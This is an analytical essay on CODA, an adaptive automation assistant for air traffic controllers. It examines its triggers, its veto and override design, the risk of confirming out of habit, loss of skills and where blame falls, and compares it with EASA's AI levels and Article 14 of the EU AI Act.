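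The engagement system also treats low engagement as a problem and aims for a moderate level. CODA's mental-state index responds the same way to tiredness and overload. A two-sided index that distinguished the two could instead leave tasks with a controller who is losing vigilance in a quiet sector.

In CODA's results, mental states were harder to predict than to measure. Bonelli reports that EEG assessed workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance reliably in real time. The predictions for workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those for stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. Such predictions can't warn of a change, and since CODA's scores combine current and predicted values, its designers could give them little or no weight until they improve.

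Even an accurate sensor can cause many unnecessary changes if overload is rare. Suppose a controller is overloaded for 100 of every 1,000 minutes, and the sensor detects 90 per cent of those minutes but also gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. It will signal overload correctly in 90 minutes and falsely in another 90, so half of its signals will be false.

The system could also require heavy traffic before it raises the level. If traffic is heavy in 90 per cent of the overloaded minutes and 20 per cent of the others, and the sensor's errors don't depend on traffic, the system will produce 81 correct signals and only 18 false ones. The number of missed minutes rises from 10 to 19. These figures are invented, but they show why a physiological signal is more useful for confirming a traffic trigger than for raising the level on its own. However, the system will miss more cases in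 which ordinary traffic overwhelms a tired controller.

IJtsma and colleagues also point out that a physiological measure of overall workload may not change if help reduces mental demand but increases frustration. The system then can't detect that its own interventions are causing the frustration.

CODA's prototype showed controllers their current and predicted mental state beside the traffic and task load, together with the reason for starting help. This makes the trigger easier to understand, but controllers can't check a stress reading against the radar display as they can a traffic count. A reading they disagree with could also distract them or reduce their trust in the system. CODA's simulation included only four controllers, too few to show whether controllers in general would accept such monitoring.

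Bonelli suggests that automation could eventually adapt to each controller's limits instead of using fixed thresholds. It would rely on a "human-machine performance envelope", which combines physiological measurements, system logs and questionnaires on topics such as trust. The envelope may work well for evaluating a simulation, but controllers can't fill in questionnaires during a traffic peak, so a live version would have to work without those answers.

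### System triggers with an operator override

A hybrid lets the system change the level and the operator overrule it. Help can then begin when the operator is too busy to ask, and the operator can reverse a change triggered by mistake. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments published since 2000, supports this combination. Trust developed better when changes were triggered by events or the user's state, visible to the user and quick to override. Switching based on performance was riskier if it was opaque or badly timed.

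Johnson also reports that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload. However, the experiments closest to CODA (the EEG experiment, the radar task of Kaber and colleagues, the Delft test and the Madrid simulation) found no significant reduction in overall workload. They were too small to refute the broader finding, but they are a reason not to assume that it applies to controllers.

An override doesn't remove the work of managing automation. The operator still has to notice, judge and respond to the changes the system gets wrong. If half of the changes are unwanted, the operator may do as much managing as before and also be surprised by the changes.

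Designers also have to decide how long an override lasts. After an override, CODA's published rule could soon raise the level again, forcing the controller to repeat the choice. If the override lasts until the controller cancels it, one who forgets it may go through the next peak without help. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the override in place and offer to lift it when traffic is next forecast to rise.

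Frequent changes also cause problems. *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (Scallen, Hancock and Duley, 1995) found that very short cycles disrupted performance when people had several tasks. In other work summarised by IJtsma and colleagues, more frequent switching improved performance but increased workload. CODA's waiting times should prevent the fastest switching, but how long they should be is unknown. Research has also concentrated on when help should start. The Delft system simply stopped helping after 30 seconds, a duration chosen in preliminary tests, and IJtsma and colleagues call for separate research on thresholds for withdrawing help.

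Delegation could limit the surprises if the controller set a ceiling for each type of task before the shift, such as automatic start for code changes and proposals for handovers. The system would change the level only below that ceiling. When it lowered the level, it could list the tasks the assistant would no longer start, so the controller would know which work had come back to them.

The system would still have to guess what the controller intends. An override shows that the controller disagreed with a change, but not whether the trigger was wrong, the timing was bad or the controller had a plan that the data didn't show. Asking for a reason immediately would add work at a bad time. Asking after the shift, with a recording of the traffic, would be more practical and could help designers decide which triggers to change.

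## Does a right of veto keep the operator in authority?

At CODA's automatic-start level, the controller can veto a task, reclaim it before the commit point or return the assistant to the manual level. The controller therefore has formal authority, meaning permission to stop the assistant and a button for doing so. Effective authority is the practical ability to use that button when it matters, which requires the controller to notice the action, understand what it will do, have time to respond and be free to refuse.

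Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction for human oversight of AI in general. They argue that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough influence over the system to act. Oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

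### Four conditions at two levels

The same failure can have opposite results at CODA's two upper levels.

| Condition that fails | Proposal level | Automatic-start level |
|---|---|---|
| The controller notices the message | The task stays with the controller | The assistant takes the task |
| The controller understands what will happen | The controller may confirm an unwanted transfer | The assistant takes the task |
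| The controller has time to respond | The task stays with the controller | The assistant takes the task |
| The controller is free to refuse | The controller may confirm under pressure | The assistant takes the task |

To stop an unwanted transfer at the automatic-start level, the controller must notice the message, understand it, have time to respond and be free to refuse. Suppose the chances of these are 90, 85, 80 and 90 per cent respectively, and that they are independent. The controller would then stop only about 55 per cent of unwanted transfers, and the other 45 per cent would go ahead. At the proposal level, where a missed message transfers nothing, about 17 per cent would go ahead. These values are invented, and heavy traffic would probably lower several of these chances together.

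A controller's freedom to veto depends on the workplace as well as the interface. In CODA's last workshop, controllers suggested that the system alert a supervisor when a controller is overloaded or tired, and Veyrié and colleagues adopted this as a requirement. The system also logs vetoes. A controller who takes back three tasks just after a fatigue alert may be right to do so, but would know that a supervisor might question the decision. Nobody has tested whether this changes what controllers do, and the instructors who reviewed the prototype weren't handling real traffic.

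Staffing could limit this freedom further. The National Research Council warned in 1998 that automation may increase capacity but will also increase traffic density. If managers give each controller more flights because the assistant handles the routine work, a controller who returns to the manual level may have more to do than one person can manage. Controllers would still be allowed to refuse the assistant's help, but they could not realistically do so. This risk would come from how employers used such a system.

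### The case for the design

Charles Billings, a physician who studied aviation safety at NASA, developed the best-known principles of human-centred automation. In *Aviation Automation* (1997), he started from responsibility. Pilots are responsible for the safety of their flights and controllers for keeping aircraft apart, so both must remain in command. He concluded that:

- operators must be actively involved and adequately informed
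- operators must be able to monitor the automation
- the automation must be predictable
- the automation must also monitor the operators
- people and automated systems must know each other's intentions

CODA's design follows several of these principles closely. The two columns show who owns each task, notices give the reason for a transfer, and a timeline shows what is coming. A controller who returns from a phone call can see which code changes the assistant has taken over, without remembering or asking. The mental-state index lets the automation monitor the operator.

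Two principles are harder to satisfy. A controller who lets a countdown run out isn't actively involved in that transfer. And although the assistant displays its own intentions, it often has no information about the controller's.

Giving up a little control over minor tasks could also strengthen the controller's command of the traffic as a whole. Controllers have limited attention, and every task they keep uses some of it. A controller who handles code changes and standard weather information during a traffic peak has complete authority over those tasks, but less time to look for conflicts. Veyrié and colleagues intend the assistant to take over routine work so that the controller can concentrate on separation, coordination and planning.

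This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025) write that CODA's simulations demonstrated that adaptive automation can balance workload, preserve awareness and sustain trust. They give no figures, and the 2026 specification, which Veyrié co-wrote along with the review, reports no demonstrated benefits. The review also describes the highest level as "full task delegation", which is much broader than the few routine tasks eligible under the 2026 specification.

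### Does silence mean agreement?

A controller who doesn't object may agree with the transfer, but may also have missed the notice, misread it or been talking to a pilot. The system receives no response in any of these cases, so it can't distinguish between them. If it treats them all as agreement, the assistant gets permission that the controller may not have intended to give.

A National Research Council panel was wary of such defaults in the cockpit. It considered data links, which let controllers send text instructions directly to an aircraft's computers, and recommended that any message affecting control of the aircraft load into the flight management system only when the pilot actively chooses to load it. The panel feared that if computers on the ground and in the air exchanged instructions by themselves, pilots would probably lose awareness of what the messages contained.

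CODA's designers could reply that a code change has much less serious consequences than a new flight path. If controllers approved types of task at the start of a shift, the assistant would also be acting on a decision they had actually made. But the published design doesn't require this approval, so a controller may never have agreed to let the assistant start a given type of task automatically.

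### Watching instead of acting

Vetoes depend on monitoring, which people tend to do worse than they expect. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, compared professional controllers who controlled simulated traffic with controllers who only monitored it while pilots kept their aircraft apart. Controllers detected conflicts less well when monitoring, and also when traffic was heavy.

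Veyrié and colleagues cite the 2005 paper *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* in support of relieving controllers during busy periods. The paper does support that aim, since controllers benefited from a computer aid that detected conflicts when the aid was reliable. But when the aid missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

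The later Delft experiment points the same way, since its controllers reported paying less attention to flights they had delegated.

The best reply is that under CODA the controller still gives clearances and looks for conflicts, and has to monitor only the assistant's routine tasks. These experiments therefore don't show that automatic code changes would make controllers worse at detecting conflicts, though they suggest that controllers would be slow to notice a wrong code change, especially in heavy traffic.

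A system could also check whether the operator is monitoring. Causse and colleagues describe FETA, a cockpit assistant that tracks a pilot's gaze and compares it with recordings of 16 experienced airline pilots. If the pilot goes too long without looking at the airspeed, a voice says "check speed". In a simulator test with five professional pilots, the prompts directed the pilots' attention to the right instruments. But in easier scenarios they slightly increased workload and speed errors, and a spoken alert can interfere with radio calls. Schwerd and Schulte (2024) reduced unnecessary alerts by also checking whether the flight data made the missed glance important.

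Another option is to reverse the roles, so that the human decides and the machine checks the decision. The Cognitive Shadow, another system in the same review, learns how a pilot makes a particular decision and warns the pilot when a choice differs from their usual pattern. For three experienced pilots, individual models predicted about 89 per cent of their decisions on whether to continue an unstable approach. The pilot stays involved because nothing happens until the pilot decides. However, this arrangement catches mistakes without taking over any work, so it wouldn't relieve an overloaded controller.

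### Confirming out of habit

Requiring confirmation keeps the operator involved only if they think before confirming. In Olson and Sarter's simulator experiment, pilots often approved actions without noticing the problems in them. This may well happen more often when requests become routine.

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier research and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of such alerts. Many overrides were justified, because many alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But frequent irrelevant alerts can lead people to dismiss later ones without reading them. Proposals that are almost always right could similarly lead operators to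 confirm out of habit.

CODA's controllers said they wouldn't adopt a system they had to check constantly. This is reasonable, since checking every detail of a routine task could take as long as doing it. But it also means the designers can't count on a careful review of each proposal.

Habitual confirmation does little harm if the assistant is almost always right and its mistakes are easy to correct, but the designers would then have to show that the assistant is safe without the controller's check. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools used by aviation organisations. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. Confirming out of habit would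 hardly count as independent verification.

Fewer, more informative requests would help. Causse and colleagues describe HARVIS, an assistant that advises pilots to abandon a landing approach when speed, glide path or aircraft configuration is outside safe limits. In a simulator test with seven professional pilots, it made these decisions more accurate and timely. The pilots trusted it more when it explained its reasoning, though the study also identified complacency as a risk. HARVIS makes suggestions only when something is wrong, so they are less likely to become routine than a steady stream of code-change proposals.

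### Practice that disappears at the busiest times

The National Research Council's panel concluded that continued automation of most functions eventually risks weakening the manual skills of the people who used to perform them. They would then react more slowly in an emergency that required those skills. Two of CODA's controllers shared this concern and recommended "moderate use" of the assistant "for keeping the skills".

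Some evidence from aviation shows that skills don't all fade equally. Casner, Geven and colleagues (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This suggests that controllers may still find it easy to issue a code change but harder to remember the pending tasks and decide which to do first.

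Adaptive automation partly answers this objection, because the controller does all the routine work in quiet periods and so practises it every day. But the assistant takes over when traffic is heavy, so the controller loses practice at making code changes while managing a difficult traffic situation. If the assistant fails at a peak, the controller has to do both at once.

The panel defined the safety margin as the time available for recovery minus the time a person needs to recover. It warned that the margin differs greatly depending on whether it is calculated from average response times or the longest ones. Suppose a controller has two minutes to take back the assistant's tasks safely, and the median controller needs one. If recovery times have the same lognormal spread of 0.6 as in the veto model, about one controller in eight would need more than two minutes, even though the median margin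 is one minute.

The panel recommended regular training and, where possible, designing systems so that recovery doesn't depend on skills that are likely to fade. For CODA, training could mean simulator sessions in which the assistant fails during a peak, or working real busy periods without it. The second option would preserve skills under realistic conditions but remove help when the controller most needs it.

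Regulators recognise the risk of de-skilling, but that doesn't show how large it is. EASA's ethics assessment for AI includes this risk, according to Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports that aviation professionals also raised the concern in an EASA survey.

### Who gets the blame?

If an automatic handover goes wrong, the log may show that a notice was on the screen for 15 seconds and that the controller didn't object. An investigator could easily treat this as the controller's decision, even if the controller was resolving a conflict at the time.

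Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Legal responsibility fell unevenly after one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted by her phone, and criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

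The case isn't a perfect parallel, because a controller who misses a notice may be doing exactly what the job requires, which makes automatic blame even less fair. European aviation's "just culture" is a partial safeguard. It aims to protect front-line staff from punishment for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience. It doesn't cover gross negligence, and it doesn't by itself determine who is responsible for a poorly chosen veto window.

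It would also help if CODA's log showed what else the controller was doing, how many other notices were on the screen and whether the assistant's information was correct. Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight into layers, in which operators correct individual outputs, developers look for patterns and redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. If many controllers miss the same kind of notice, the developers and the employer are responsible for changing it.

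### How far did the 1998 panel think automation should go?

The National Research Council's panel recommended high levels of decision automation only for tasks with "relatively little uncertainty and risk". For riskier or more uncertain tasks, the panel said the computer should at most suggest a preferred option. Anyone who automated these tasks further would have to prevent losses of vigilance, awareness, skills and teamwork, counteract complacency, and make sure that people could recover from a failure and resolve any resulting conflict between aircraft.

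On the ten-level scale, this puts the limit for riskier tasks at level 4. CODA's automatic-start level is close to level 6, so it fits the recommendation only for tasks with low risk and low uncertainty. The eligibility rules address both conditions by excluding separation and any situation that makes delegation ambiguous. An ordinary code change probably meets both.

The panel also advised that when a computer suggests a single option, the human should carry it out by hand or by voice, because this would encourage the human to review it. CODA's proposal level requires less of the controller, who only confirms the suggestion before the assistant carries it out. Olson and Sarter's results, published three years later, cast doubt on whether even an active step ensures a proper review.

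European guidance has since become more open to automatic action. EASA now has guidance for systems that select and carry out actions under human oversight, and has proposed guidance for systems that work with little or no human supervision. But in its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The 1998 panel limited automation according to risk and uncertainty, whereas EASA relies more on evidence that a particular system and its human role will work.

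### The European aviation agency's levels

EASA's *Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) classifies AI systems by how people and machines share decisions and actions. The table adds the closest parts of CODA.

| EASA level | Who decides and acts | Closest part of CODA |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B, assistance | The AI supports the human, who takes the decisions and carries out all actions | Reminders and recommendations |
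| 2A, cooperation, and 2B, collaboration | The AI can select and carry out actions, while the human oversees it and can override it at any time | Proposal and automatic-start levels |
| 3A, advanced automation | The AI decides and acts, with a human as a safeguard | None |
| 3B, advanced automation | The AI decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA's boundary between Levels 1 and 2 depends on who carries out the action. Level 2 therefore includes both actions that the assistant carries out after confirmation and actions that start automatically. EASA's main levels don't separate approval from veto, although this is the main difference between CODA's two upper levels.

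The split between 2A and 2B doesn't settle the matter either. Veyrié and colleagues associate Level 2B with the ability to change strategies and reallocate tasks in real time, while the human and the AI share an understanding of the situation. CODA resembles 2B in that it reallocates tasks during operation, but it follows fixed rules and doesn't negotiate with the controller. Its designers call it an early exploration rather than a mature 2B system.

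At Level 2, the human must keep "full oversight" and be able to override the system's actions "at any time". A short veto window can't meet this requirement by itself, because it closes before the assistant starts the task. Reclaim lets the controller take the task back until the commit point. After that, the controller can only correct the result, and the overview of the levels doesn't specify whether a correction counts as an override. It also doesn't set a minimum time, in seconds, for an override.

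If controllers regularly miss notices, the system might be classified as Level 2 but work more like Level 3A, with the assistant making decisions and a human occasionally intervening. EASA holds the human user accountable at Levels 1 and 2, but states that Level 3 will need special consideration because authority passes to the AI. Misclassifying a system could therefore leave the controller accountable for decisions that the assistant effectively makes.

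Besides the restriction set by the classification, EASA will initially exclude machine learning components trained on labelled examples from the two most demanding software assurance levels for air traffic management. These levels apply to software whose failure could have the most serious effects. CODA's restriction to non-critical tasks would make it easier to avoid this exclusion.

None of this is binding on CODA yet. EASA published its first proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and focus on systems that learn from data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

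Because the specifications focus on data, they could cover only part of CODA. The models that estimate a controller's mental state learn from data, so the specifications would probably cover them. The switching rule is a set of thresholds written by people and may not count as AI under this proposal. In June 2026, EASA also proposed a third issue of its concept paper and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds Level 3 and symbolic AI, a family of methods that use explicit rules and logic. It is unclear whether a few thresholds would count as symbolic AI, although they determine when the assistant may act without asking.

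### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. To the extent appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
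- intervene or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover.

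Air traffic control isn't on the Annex III list. Article 14 affects aviation mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. When EU institutions write aviation rules for AI safety components, they must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements. The two dates therefore don't determine when an air traffic control centre must comply, and the aviation rules will have to set that date. Annex III does include emotion recognition, but the Act is unclear on whether this covers stress estimates like CODA's.

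If Article 14's requirements did apply, a short veto window would meet some of them better than others.

| Requirement | Would a short veto window meet it? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | No; this needs training and clear displays | How well a busy controller must be able to monitor |
| Stay aware of overreliance | No | Whether training is enough if controllers still miss notices |
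| Interpret the output | Only if the notice is clear and the controller has time to read it | How much explanation is enough |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Partly, until the window closes; reclaim is also necessary | How long the window must be, and whether a later correction counts as reversal |
| Stop the system safely | No; returning to the manual level is closer | What happens to tasks already under way |

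The last requirement is another reason for CODA's designers to specify what happens to the assistant's existing tasks when the controller selects the manual level. To halt safely, the assistant might cancel a code change that hasn't started, but warn the controller about a handover message that has already gone out.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a length for the veto window, and the words "appropriate and proportionate" allow different windows for different tasks. But it also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which makes it hard to defend a veto button that controllers rarely manage to use in time. A five-second window may satisfy a purely formal reading of the right to override, but under a stricter reading the developer would need evidence that controllers can notice, understand and stop an unwanted action in that time while handling realistic traffic.
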